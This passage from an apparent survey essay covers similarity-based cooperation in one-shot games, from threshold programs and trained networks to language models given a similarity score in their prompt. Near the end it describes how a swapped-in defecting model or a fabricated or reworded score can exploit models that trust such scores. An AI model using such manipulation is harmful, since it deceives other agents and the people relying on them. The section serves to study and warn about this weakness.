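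They present this as a kind of noise that does obstruct cooperation as it increases. However, the condition printed in their proposition, Gp ≥ 0, is true for every p, so even a signal that is always false would support cooperation. The correct condition follows from the payoffs.

Suppose both players pick the threshold ε. Their programs always cooperate, since a false reading of 0 is also below the threshold, and each player gets G. If player 1 switches to DefectBot, player 2's program defects when its reading is genuine and cooperates when it is false. Player 1 then gets 1 + G(1 − p). Player 1 gains nothing by switching if Gp ≥ 1.

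This is the 1/G condition, with the chance p of a genuine reading in place of the chance of retaliation. G must still be at least 2, because a small cut in the threshold changes behaviour only when readings are genuine, which shrinks the gain and the loss by the same factor. With G = 3, full cooperation survives as long as at least a third of the readings are genuine. DefectBot earns 2.5 at p = ½, which is less than the 3 from full cooperation, but it earns 3.25 at p = ¼.

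Lower thresholds are more fragile. If both players pick θ, their programs still cooperate on every false reading, but on genuine ones only with probability θ/ε. The copies earn less than before, while DefectBot still earns 1 + G(1 − p) because it lives off the false readings. The switch does not pay only if

θ/ε ≥ (1 − p) / ((G − 1)p).

With G = 3 and p = ½, the threshold has to be at least half of ε, so tampering eliminates the least cooperative of the cooperative equilibria first. In the equilibria where nobody cooperates, both thresholds now have to be below 0, because a program with a threshold of exactly 0 cooperates whenever someone has falsified its reading.

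One program may also be easier to fool than the other. Suppose that player 1's program always gets genuine readings, player 2's gets them half of the time, both thresholds are ε, and G = 3. Player 1 can lower their threshold to ε/2, so that their program always defects. Player 2's program still cooperates 75% of the time, because it cooperates whenever the reading is false and half of the time when it is genuine. Player 1 then gets 3.25, more than the 3 they get from full cooperation, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium even though both programs get genuine readings more than a third of the time. In general, full cooperation is an equilibrium only if each program's chance of a genuine reading, multiplied by G, is at least twice the other program's chance.

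### Signals that report only "same" or "different"

Economists had studied noisy recognition of strategies well before Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues defined their game. In Block and Levine's *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games* (2015), each player commits to a code of conduct, which specifies how everyone should respond to signals about one another's codes. In their simplest example, each player privately sees one bit that indicates whether the two codes are the same, and the bit may be wrong. Their Prisoner's Dilemma is the one used here with G = 5.

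Let e be the chance that a player mistakes a copy for a stranger, and q the chance that a player recognises a stranger as one. The code is to cooperate on "same" and defect on "different". Two players who follow it each expect G − (G − 1)e, while a player who always defects against it expects 1 + G(1 − q). The code is an equilibrium if

q ≥ e + (1 − e)/G.

With G = 5 this is Block and Levine's condition, q ≥ 1/5 + 4e/5. With G = 3 and e = 0.1, players have to recognise strangers at least 40% of the time. If they never misread copies, the condition reduces to q ≥ 1/G.

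Unlike the threshold game with uniform noise, this works for every G above 1, provided the bit is accurate enough. A player who deviates slightly is as likely to trigger the alarm as one who always defects, so a small deviation gains nothing. For the same reason, a harmless variation in the code also triggers the alarm with probability q.

A much weaker signal is enough if the players meet more than once. Block and Levine consider the case where players never misread copies. With G = 5, a single game needs q ≥ 1/5. For two rounds, the code "play tit-for-tat on 'same', always defect on 'different'" needs only q ≥ 1/10. Tit-for-tat means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. For ten rounds, a code that cooperates until the other player defects needs only q ≥ 1/42. Repetition by itself deters early defection, so the remaining temptation is to defect in the last round.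 That gains only 1, while a player recognised as a stranger loses cooperation in every round.

Their general theorem builds on the same idea. Some outcomes of repeated games are only approximately stable, because players can make small gains by deviating. A slight chance of detecting the deviation directly can remove those gains. Block and Levine's *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication* extends the approach to groups in which only some players receive informative signals. Those players can share what they know in public messages, and in equilibrium they do so truthfully.

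None of this determines whether a population would arrive at cooperation, since always defecting is also an equilibrium. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1999) addresses that question with a model in which randomly paired players mostly copy strategies already in use and very rarely try new ones. A strategy takes over in the long run if it earns more than each other strategy in any mixture of just those two where it has the majority. If players can perfectly recognise when an opponent uses the same strategy as they do, the long-run outcome is full cooperation. If recognition is poor enough, the outcome is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. Between these extremes, the degree of cooperation depends on how reliable recognition is, and in some circumstances the outcome is worse than the Nash equilibrium.

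A cooperative code needs a better signal to outperform a rival in an evenly split population than to be an equilibrium. With Block and Levine's noisy bit, G = 3 and DefectBot as the rival, the cooperative code earns (3 − 2e + q)/2 on average and DefectBot earns (5 − 3q)/2. The code is ahead only if q is more than (1 + e)/2. If copies are never misread (e = 0), the code must recognise strangers more than half of the time to be ahead, whereas a third is enough to keep it stable once established.

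### Programs that respond gradually

The programs so far switch abruptly from cooperation to defection, but a program could instead become gradually less likely to cooperate as the reading rises. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues analyse a program that always cooperates at a reading of 0. Its probability of cooperating falls linearly to 0 at a reading of a, so at a/2 it cooperates half of the time.

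Players in this version can submit almost any rule that assigns a probability of cooperating to each reading, so the gap between thresholds no longer works as a measure of difference. The signal compares the two rules directly. It takes the difference between their probabilities of cooperating at every reading from 0 to K, averages these differences, and adds uniform noise between 0 and ε. For a greater than ε and K greater than ε, two copies of the gradual program are an equilibrium if and only if

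1 + aK/ε ≤ G.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose player 1 changes their program so that the difference rises from 0 to a small amount d. Both programs get higher readings, so each cooperates less often by d/a. Player 1 can also concentrate the whole change in the window of width ε where all the readings will fall. An average difference of d over a range of K adds up to Kd, and concentrating this in the window lowers player 1's cooperation by a further Kd/ε. Player 1 therefore gains d/a + Kd/ε and loses G·d/a. Multiplying both by a/d gives the condition.

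With K = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and G = 3, a can be at most 0.4. The average reading between copies is 0.05, so they cooperate 1 − 0.05/0.4 = 87.5% of the time, and each player gets 2.75.

At a = 0.4, player 1 has only just enough incentive to submit a copy. Player 1 could instead submit a program that is identical except that it defects at every reading from 0.117 to 0.217. Its average difference from the original is 0.117, so all of its readings fall in that range and it always defects. The original program still cooperates 58.3% of the time, so player 1 gets 2.75, the same as for submitting a copy. If a were raised to 0.5, copies would cooperate 90% of the time and get 2.8 each, but the corresponding change to the program would earn 2.93.

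Reducing the noise would not raise the 87.5%. If ε falls to 0.05, the highest stable a falls to 0.2, and copies cooperate as often as before. This is because the signal averages over readings up to 0.5, while two copies only receive readings up to 0.1. A player can therefore make a large change at the readings copies receive while keeping the average small. This fits Oesterheld's view that a useful signal should compare what programs do against a similar opponent.

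The gradual program's advantage is its tolerance. In this same game, a program with a sharp threshold of 0.1 is also an equilibrium, by the same reasoning, and its copies always cooperate. The two programs treat an opponent that differs from them as follows:

| Difference from the opponent | Sharp threshold of 0.1 cooperates | Gradual program (a = 0.4) cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 87.5% |
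| 0.02 | 80% | 82.5% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 62.5% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 37.5% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% |

The sharp program does better only against opponents that are very nearly copies. The gradual program is more tolerant but gives opponents a weaker incentive to keep the difference small. Each increase of 0.01 in the difference reduces the cooperation an opponent receives by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 10 points from the sharp program. A larger a makes the program more tolerant but also makes shading more profitable, until a reaches the limit of 0.4. DefectBot gains nothing from this leniency because its difference from the gradual program is 0.4, at which the program never cooperates.

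Suppose two authors write gradual programs, one with a = 0.4 and the other with a = 0.3. The programs differ by 0.1, and the authors get 1.875 and 2.375. Sharp programs with the same proportional mismatch, at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.075, would have given them 1.25 and 2.25. But gradual programs' tolerance towards each other doesn't extend to other designs. The sharp program and the gradual one differ by 0.25, so when they meet, the sharp program always defects and the gradual one cooperates a quarter of the time.

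## Neural networks trained to cooperate with similar networks

The programs in the last two sections have so few parameters that algebra is enough to find their equilibria. A neural network has thousands or billions of weights, and training changes them in small steps towards a higher payoff. A cooperative equilibrium is of little use if training never reaches it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* tested in 2023 whether training does reach one, using pairs of networks that started from different random weights and received only a difference signal about each other.

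### A Prisoner's Dilemma with functions as actions

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cooperates just by choosing one of two options. Researchers have built more complex versions for learning agents, but these generally allow cooperation for reasons other than similarity, such as repeated play. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues wanted a one-shot game in which cooperating is hard to learn and only similarity between the players can support it.

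In their high-dimensional Prisoner's Dilemma, an action is a function that takes ten numbers and returns three. One fixed function, f_C, represents cooperation and another, f_D, represents defection. The closer a player's function is to f_C, the more the player cooperates. The payoffs are

player 1's payoff = −(distance from player 1's function to f_D) − G × (distance from player 2's function to f_C).

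Each distance is an average over 50 fixed inputs, in units of the distance between f_C and f_D. The experiments use G = 5, so full cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −5, while a player who defects alone gets 0 and leaves the other with −6. These are the usual payoffs for G = 5 with 6 subtracted from each, so the incentives are the same. If both players choose the function halfway between f_C and f_D, each gets −3. Payoffs below −5 are possible even when nobody cooperates, because a function can be far from both targets.

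Each player submits a network with about 9,000 weights, far fewer than a language model has. The network takes eleven inputs, the ten numbers and the reading of the difference signal, so it can behave differently towards similar and dissimilar opponents.

The signal compares the networks' outputs, not their weights. It runs both networks on 50 inputs, combined with hypothetical readings between 0 and 0.2, and averages the distance between their outputs. Each player's reading is this average plus noise of up to 0.1. Because the hypothetical readings are close to those that similar networks actually receive, it is harder for a network to defect at those readings while looking similar at others. The signal in the game with gradual programs was vulnerable to this.

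### Practising on copies and random networks

Before the two networks meet, each is briefly pretrained on its own with a method called Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random (CCDR). The method adjusts the network to maximise the sum of its payoffs against a copy of itself and against a randomly generated network.

A copy changes whenever the network changes, so moving towards f_C raises the network's payoff against a copy. A random network does not adapt, so defecting against it gives a higher payoff. Only the reading distinguishes the two opponents, so pretraining pushes the network to cooperate at a reading of 0 and to defect at high readings. Pretraining uses noiseless signals and takes 100 training steps, or about half a minute on a laptop.

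The networks then play against each other in alternating best-response training. One network stays fixed while the other takes up to 1,000 small steps, keeping only those that raise its own payoff, and then they swap roles. This continues for 1,000 turns. Either network can drift towards defection, so the procedure tests whether cooperation survives when each is trained only to raise its own payoff.

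After pretraining, the networks in all 28 runs cooperated at low readings and moved gradually towards defection at higher ones, as intended. After the best-response phase, 26 of the 28 pairs were still partly cooperating. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, which is 56% of the way from mutual defection to full cooperation. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.19, and the worst-off player in the 26 successful runs got −4.854, hardly better than mutual defection.

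Without pretraining, all 26 runs ended near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.257. In every run, at least one player got less than −5.

The two players' final payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average in the pretrained runs. This fits the theorem that the best equilibria give both players equal payoffs when copies look most similar, although the theorem covers only threshold programs.

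To check that the pairs had reached an equilibrium, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues made 10,000 small random changes to each network. In 25 of the 26 successful runs, no change raised the network's payoff against its opponent, and in the other run three did. Before the best-response phase, almost half of such changes had raised the payoff, as expected when small changes can still improve a network. The test covers only small changes, so a very different network might still do better.

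The experiment shows that networks can cooperate without having the same weights. But both networks in a pair had the same architecture and pretraining, so it provides little evidence about networks that different teams build in different ways. The networks were also given a measure of their similarity and didn't have to work it out themselves. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues conjectured that agents might instead cooperate when they find that similar learning procedures produced them. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report stable cooperation between agents that infer for themselves how similar they are.

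### Why cooperation needs a head start and then erodes

Cooperating with similar opponents is the best response to a network that does the same. But if the opponent ignores its readings, the best response is to defect. So when two networks are untrained, neither gains by learning to cooperate with similar opponents until the other has learned it. They are also unlikely to learn it by accident, since a network would have to approximate the complicated function f_C, and only at low readings.

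Pretraining solves this problem by using the network's own copy as its opponent, since the copy already responds in the right way. However, it does not train the network to form an equilibrium. The pairs cooperated almost fully after pretraining but quickly unlearned part of that cooperation.

This probably happened because the networks responded too weakly to small differences. With G = 5, a network deters small deviations only if it moves towards defection at least a fifth as far as its opponent does. Pretraining does little to ensure this. Copies always produce a reading of 0 and random networks usually produce high ones, so the network is rarely trained on the readings in between. It can do well against both while responding so gradually that an opponent still benefits from defecting slightly more.

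A gentle slope also makes a network cooperate with opponents that are too different from it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues point out that learning to tell copies from random networks is poor preparation for telling cooperative opponents from trained, uncooperative ones, because an opponent trained to defect may look much more similar to the network than a random one does. They therefore expect the method to fail in some games where similarity could support cooperation. In other games, training against random networks could itself do harm, because the best response to a random opponent often does badly against a rational one. This is not a problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the best response to any opponent that does not react.

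### Learners that anticipate each other

Alternating best-response training does not account for the opponent's learning. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, each learner predicts the opponent's next training step and changes its own weights partly to influence that step. A learner can gain by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection, because this moves the opponent's training towards cooperation.

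Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues tried LOLA without pretraining in 128 settings, with five runs each. Some runs produced networks much like the pretrained ones, and some of these networks kept cooperating through a later best-response phase. But changing only the random starting weights often turned success into failure. Only six settings had at least three runs that ended the LOLA phase with both players above −5. In the best of these settings, 12 of 20 further runs reached that level, and the average payoff in those 12 was about −3.6.

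Two settings passed the same test after a best-response phase. They succeeded in about three fifths of their further runs, but their average payoffs were only about −4.3, less than a fifth of the way to full cooperation. Training was also unstable. Payoffs could jump in a single step, and networks trained with LOLA sometimes stopped cooperating after they had learned to, so the outcome depended partly on when training stopped.

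### Learning with full access to the opponent

An opponent's weights would give a network more information than a single number, but they are an awkward input. At least one of the two networks would have to take as input a network at least as large as itself, while most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, add that weights describe behaviour poorly, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. They avoid the problem by having a language model write each player's strategy as readable code. Other researchers have kept using numerical learning by making the programs very small.

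*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) does this with the simulation design behind the ε-grounded FairBot. Each program has four adjustable probabilities: how often it predicts its opponent's move before acting, and how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation, after predicting defection and without making a prediction. It must act without a prediction at least one time in a thousand, so that the two programs do not predict each other forever. The payoffs are ten times those in the table for G = 3, and the programs adjust their probabilities after every one-shot game.

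Learners that treated the opponent as fixed always ended up defecting. Even when they started close to the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperation began to decay after a few hundred steps. Hutter traced the decay to both learners predicting less often. Copying an opponent's predicted moves can turn one random defection into a chain of retaliation, so cooperating unconditionally is slightly better against an opponent that is almost an ε-grounded FairBot. But once a learner stops reacting to its opponent, the opponent has less reason to cooperate with it.

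Learners trained with LOLA, or with a related method called Stable Opponent Shaping, reached payoffs close to the 30 that full cooperation gives. After 1,000 steps of LOLA, the better-off player averaged 29.2 and the other 28.7. LOLA was much more reliable here than in the 2023 experiment, probably because the learners had a built-in ability to predict the opponent and only four probabilities to set.

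The same methods did much worse in Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way. When learners ignored each other's learning, one player ended up always giving way, and the average payoff was 20. When some versions of the opponent-aware methods looked too far ahead, each player expected the other to give way, so neither did and each got −30.

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) simplifies the programs further, to one number each. Player 1 picks θ₁ and player 2 picks θ₂, both between −5 and 5. Player 1 cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂) and player 2 with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The coupling γ determines how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's number. When γ = 0, it doesn't depend on the other's number at all, and the learners end up defecting.

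Suppose both numbers start at 0, so that each player cooperates half of the time. If player 1 raises θ₁ slightly, player 1's probability of cooperating rises by d and player 2's by γd. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, player 1 loses d and gains Gγd, so learning moves towards cooperation if γ is greater than 1/G. Todorov and colleagues derive the threshold for any symmetric game with two actions. Their Prisoner's Dilemma pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and pays 5 to a lone defector and 0 to the other player. The threshold for this game is 3/7, and the outcome of their simulations switched from defection to cooperation when γ was close to that value.

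Passing the threshold does not make full cooperation an equilibrium. At γ = 0.7, two players who both choose 5 almost certainly cooperate and get 3 each. But if player 1 lowers its choice to about −4.7, it cooperates only 23% of the time while player 2 still cooperates 85% of the time, so player 1 gets almost 4. A player who tried only small changes would not find this gain, because σ is nearly flat where both players already cooperate.

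At γ = 1.5, full cooperation is an equilibrium, but largely because players cannot simply choose to defect. A player who drops from 5 to −5 against an opponent at 5 still cooperates 92% of the time, while the opponent's cooperation falls to 8%, leaving the player with a payoff of about 0.3. In the program game, anyone can submit DefectBot and be sure of a payoff of at least 1.

Todorov and colleagues also let each player learn how its behaviour depends on the two numbers, using a very small neural network. Players that began with a strong dependence on each other's numbers reached high joint payoffs, but those that began with none did not reliably learn it. So even with full access to the opponent's parameters, players needed a starting point much like the one that pretraining gave the networks in 2023.

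More information can even prevent learners from cooperating, as Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents played 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, half of them against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. When the agents had to work out from the moves whom they were facing, they learned to cooperate with each other. When they received the fixed strategy's parameters, or a label identifying the other learner, they ended up defecting. Weis and colleagues' explanation is that agents that have to infer their opponent's strategy learn to adapt to it during the game, which lets each push the other towards cooperation. This mechanism requires repeated rounds, so it cannot work in the one-shot game.

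## Language models told how similar they are to the other player

The networks in the last section had to learn how to use a difference signal, but a language model can receive the signal as a sentence in its prompt and respond without any training on the game. In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues tested how models respond to such a sentence. They used a similarity score instead of a difference signal, with 100% meaning that the two players reason alike.

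Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models given no such score consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reason before answering.

### Nine models and one sentence

The prompt lists the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma with G = 2 and instructs the model to maximise its own points. It labels the actions A0 and A1 and does not use the words "cooperate" and "defect". It states that the other agent's decision-making is X% similar to the model's own, that each agent is independently trying to maximise its own points, and that the other agent sees the same information. The model replies with a probability for each action.

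The first version of the sentence described the model only as X% similar to its opponent. Some models took this to mean a vague likeness in style or values, while others took it as the chance that the two answers were correlated or that both players drew from the same distribution. Kundu and colleagues therefore specified that the score measured how similarly the two players reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem.

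The experiment covered similarity scores from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with ten answers per model at each score. Because this sample is small, the standard error is around 16 percentage points for a model that cooperates about half of the time.

| Model | Behaviour as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From full defection to full cooperation, with a sharp switch |
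| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | The same, but spread over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From full defection to full cooperation |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, and never above that |
| GPT-4o | Randomises throughout, and cooperates slightly more as the score rises |

The six models in the first three rows reach full cooperation at similarity scores between 60% and 80%. When the prompt doesn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defects essentially every time. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperate when the prompt says that a score exists but is not available, so being told that someone has compared the two players can be enough to make these models cooperate.

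Other models might behave quite differently. Kundu and colleagues chose their models partly to keep costs down, and so left out the most capable ones. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma without similarity scores and found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%. The company that made a model was the best predictor of its cooperation, but a company's rate could change greatly between generations. It fell 33-fold for OpenAI's models and rose sevenfold for Google's.

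### Is a similar player's choice evidence?

Suppose a model plays against an exact copy of itself, with G = 3. The copy will almost certainly make the same choice, so the model almost certainly gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken, which here is cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, and the model's choice does not cause the copy's. Defecting earns the model 1 more whatever the copy does, so causal decision theory recommends defecting.

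Evidential reasoners can point out that they get 3 against their copies, while causal reasoners get 1 against theirs. Causal reasoners can reply that this comparison is unfair, because the evidential reasoners faced cooperative opponents and would have got 4 by defecting. Kundu and colleagues argue that the question of which theory is right matters more for AI agents than for people, since two agents may use the same module to decide, but they do not try to settle it.

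The models' written reasoning contains both kinds of argument. At a score of 100%, GPT 5.4 mini reasoned that defecting is dominant, that the other player reasons the same way, and that both will therefore defect. It used the similarity to predict the other player's move, but not to compare mutual defection with mutual cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same argument in one answer at 100% and one at 80%. In another answer at 80%, it calculated that cooperating would earn 1.6 and defecting 1.4, and cooperated. This may explain Haiku's odd curve, since a higher score strengthens the case for cooperating but also makes it easier to conclude that both players will see that defecting is dominant.

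Kundu and colleagues also had another language model check the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important for every model, and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrationality, the idea that players in symmetric positions will reach the same decision and should choose with that in mind, became more common as similarity scores rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning traces. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produces a model's answer, but this evidence suggests the models cooperated because they expected to gain from it.

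More capable models may be more inclined to reason this way. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory.

### The b-similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues turn the evidential argument into an equilibrium concept. Both players start with the same strategy, and one considers switching to another. That player expects the other to make the same switch with probability b and otherwise to keep the original strategy. The original strategy is a b-similarity equilibrium if no switch raises the player's expected payoff.

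When b = 0, the other player never follows, and the definition gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b = 1, the other player always follows, so both players must already be using whichever shared strategy is best for them.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma with parameter G, suppose both players cooperate with probability x and one considers switching to probability y. The other player then cooperates with probability (1 − b)x + by on average, and the switching player expects

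G × [(1 − b)x + by] + 1 − y.

The terms that contain y add up to (Gb − 1)y. If b is greater than 1/G, a higher y is always better, and full cooperation is the only equilibrium. If b is less than 1/G, full defection is the only equilibrium. If b equals 1/G, any shared probability of cooperating is an equilibrium.

With G = 3, cooperation is therefore stable when b is at least 1/3, and defection is stable when b is at most 1/3. If b is ½ and both players cooperate, a player expects 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 from defecting, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. If b is 0.2, the expected payoff from defecting is 3 × 0.8 + 1 = 3.4, so cooperation breaks down.

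There is a single threshold only when the payoffs are additive. With the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are not additive, defection is stable only up to b = 1/4, and full cooperation is stable from b = 2/3. In between, the players cooperate with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b), which is 2/3 when b = 1/2. Some games with three actions have no b-similarity equilibrium for any b strictly between 0 and 1.

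### Predicted and observed switching points

The experiment's main game has G = 2, so a model that treats the score as b should switch from defecting to cooperating at 50%. The six models that responded steadily to the score reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. Gemini came closest to this prediction when Kundu and colleagues set its reasoning effort to high, defecting below 50% and cooperating above it. At low effort, its switch was the most gradual.

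The models also responded to changes in the payoffs much as the theory predicts. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and this made no real difference to their behaviour. Raising G to 5 lowers the threshold to 20%, and raising it to 10 lowers the threshold to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the similarity score reached a level between 10% and 30%. Claude cooperated more at low scores but still stopped cooperating at very high ones, and GPT 5.4 mini kept defecting.

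When the prompt ranked the outcomes without giving numerical payoffs, there was no threshold to calculate. The models mostly made up payoffs, usually the same ones as in the main experiment. They also behaved similarly in both experiments, but without given payoffs they cooperated much less at the similarity scores where they were switching between defecting and cooperating.

A score of 60% also does not specify what the other player does in the remaining 40% of cases. Most models assumed that it would defect, which gives the threshold of 1/G. A few assumed that it would do the opposite of what they did. Cooperating is then worthwhile only if the score is at least (G + 1)/(2G), or 75% when G = 2. Claude's figures of 1.6 and 1.4 follow from this assumption. The assumption cannot explain how the other models behaved, because it gives a threshold of 60% for G = 5, far above the scores at which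 Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma switched.

### Different wording and different games

Describing the players as "30% different" or "30% dissimilar" instead of "70% similar" changed how several models behaved, although the descriptions are equivalent in the theory. Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini behaved much as before, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. With the new wording, Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude always defected.

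Adding a third player also reduced cooperation. In the public goods game, each of three players holds one point and can contribute it. A contributed point grows to 1.5 and is split equally among the three, so the contributor loses half a point overall and each of the others gains half a point. If each of the other two follows with probability b, contributing pays when b is at least ½, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with G = 2. But only Gemini cooperated at high rates from 60% similarity upwards. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, Gemma contributed only at 100% similarity, and Claude never contributed.

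The models cooperated less than their own payoffs justified. With two other players and a score of 50%, one player follows on average, as the calculation above assumes. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this score is less reassuring with two other players because both follow only a quarter of the time, but exactly one follows half of the time, and contributing still brings in something when that happens.

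The Traveler's Dilemma is a pricing game in which two sellers choose prices from 2 to 5 and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. In theory, both should choose 5 when b is above 2/3. DeepSeek mostly undercut at a similarity score of 100%, where the theoretical case against undercutting is clearest. Gemma chose 5 only when the score was 100%, and then about 60% of the time.

Low scores mattered more in games where cooperation does not require similarity. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by going after a stag together, but either can safely catch a hare alone. Without a score, most models hunted the stag, but a low score made them do so less often. In Chicken, Gemma always drove straight at a score of 0%. It reasoned that a completely different player would not make the same choice, so there would be no crash. But a score of 0% could equally mean that the two players decide independently,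 in which case driving straight risks a crash, the worst outcome in the game.

### What the score measures

In the main experiment, the score was just a number in the prompt. Kundu and colleagues then told the models that it came from a particular benchmark that both players had supposedly completed. The prompt described the benchmark, gave sample questions and asked the model to think hard about how much it mattered for the decision.

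They used seven published benchmarks on subjects including moral dilemmas, decision theory, expert-level academic questions and career interests. They also made three of their own. The most relevant compares how the two models play the Prisoner's Dilemma at each similarity score. The other two discard the models' own answers and compare random coin tosses or die rolls that an external process generates for each model.

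The choice of benchmark made little difference. Models cooperated at slightly lower similarity scores than on most other benchmarks when the score came from decision theory, academic questions or play in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. Claude behaved more regularly when the prompt named any benchmark, and generally cooperated at high rates from 60% upwards. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that matching coin tosses or die rolls gave no information about the other player, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the match was 100%. Kundu and colleagues compare this to people being more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

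They then calculated real similarity scores for five of the models on four benchmarks, using 150 questions from each. One method measured how often two models gave the same answer. In the second, a model read the other player's answers and reasoning and judged how similar the two models were. The judging model was not shown its own answers or told that its estimate would be used in a game.

Almost all of the scores were between 62% and 99%, except for measured agreement on the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which were hard for these models. Models judging one another from those same questions still rated themselves very similar. The ratings depended more on which model was judging than on the benchmark or the model being judged. The ratings were lower when the judge saw only the answers but stayed high when it saw only the reasoning, so two models can evidently write similar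 explanations and reach different conclusions.

The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma with these scores. Kundu and colleagues report average payoffs, and because G = 2, subtracting 1 from the average payoff gives the rate of cooperation:

| Source of the score | Measured agreement | Judged from answers and reasoning | Judged from answers only | Judged from reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
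| Decision theory | 43% | 55% | 71% | 62% |
| Personality | 71% | 63% | 40% | 80% |
| Moral choices | 73% | 73% | 67% | 70% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2% | 62% | 41% | 57% |

The method can greatly affect how often models cooperate. In the last row, the same models, with answers to the same questions, cooperated 2% of the time when the score measured their agreement and 62% of the time when they judged it themselves.

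These results compare well with those from other ways of getting models to cooperate. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that models achieved about 80% of the possible gain when they could sign contracts that made payments depend on their actions, 70% when they could delegate to a mediator, and 59% when they played repeatedly. But these percentages are averages over four dilemmas, while the similarity results come from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, and telling models how similar they are worked less well with three players.

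### Who can exploit a model that trusts its score

GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity score in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If it also defected in these matches, the five models could cooperate at most 80% of the time on average, which is the rate in the table for personality questions judged from reasoning only. The other four models must then have cooperated every time, including against GPT 5.4 mini, which would have got a payoff of 3 against each of them and left them with 0. The high similarity scores did not distinguish the model that always defects from the models that cooperate.

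The main difference between a b-similarity equilibrium and a program equilibrium is that in the first, a model treats its own choice as evidence about the other player's choice, while in the second, a person chooses which program to submit, knowing that the other program will respond to it. With threshold programs, for example, switching to a defecting program changes the similarity reading.

Suppose a company's model will face an opponent that cooperates at scores of 70% or more, and the reported score is 90%. With G = 3, the company gets 3 if its own model cooperates. If it replaces the model with GPT 5.4 mini and the score stays the same, it gets 4. If somebody recalculates the score and it falls below 70%, the company gets 1. By the 1/G condition, the switch is unprofitable only if it lowers the score below 70% at least a third of the time. The opponent's evidential reasoning doesn't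 deter the company. The company could reason evidentially about the people who chose the other model, but the score only measures how similar the models are.

An attacker may not need a similar model, because a fabricated score would work against any model that relies on it. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the prompt explained that the score compared random sequences. Mentioning a score without giving one might be enough against Gemini, Grok or Qwen. Describing the same number as a difference instead of a similarity, however, stopped Claude from cooperating. Kundu and colleagues warn against relying on scores that nobody can verify.

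A careful evidential reasoner would give less weight to a score it doubts. Suppose the score is genuine with probability p, and the other player always defects if the score is false. Cooperating then makes sense only if p times the score is at least 1/G. With G = 3, p must be at least 37% for a score of 90% and at least 83% for a score of 40%. Even a genuine score adds nothing if the model already knows what the other player will do. A model that recognises GPT 5.4 mini and knows that it always defects should defect too, however similar their answers on a personality test.

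### Shared reasoning, shared identity and shared history

A model might cooperate with a similar player because it regards that player as itself, or because it expects both of them to make the same choice. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) varied how the prompt described the other player in a repeated public goods game. The amount models contributed changed depending on whether the prompt called the other player the same model or "another AI agent". That result alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model told that it is playing itself can also infer that the other player will reason as it does.

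In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (2026), Za, Panos and Čuhel studied seven models in more than 200,000 decisions. They varied separately whether the other player was the same model and whether it would reach the same conclusion. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. Their apparent loyalty to their own kind was therefore an inference about correlated choices. The researchers also found that telling models to be rational had opposite effects in different model families. This fits the disagreement between causal and evidential reasoning, but does not show that the disagreement caused the difference.

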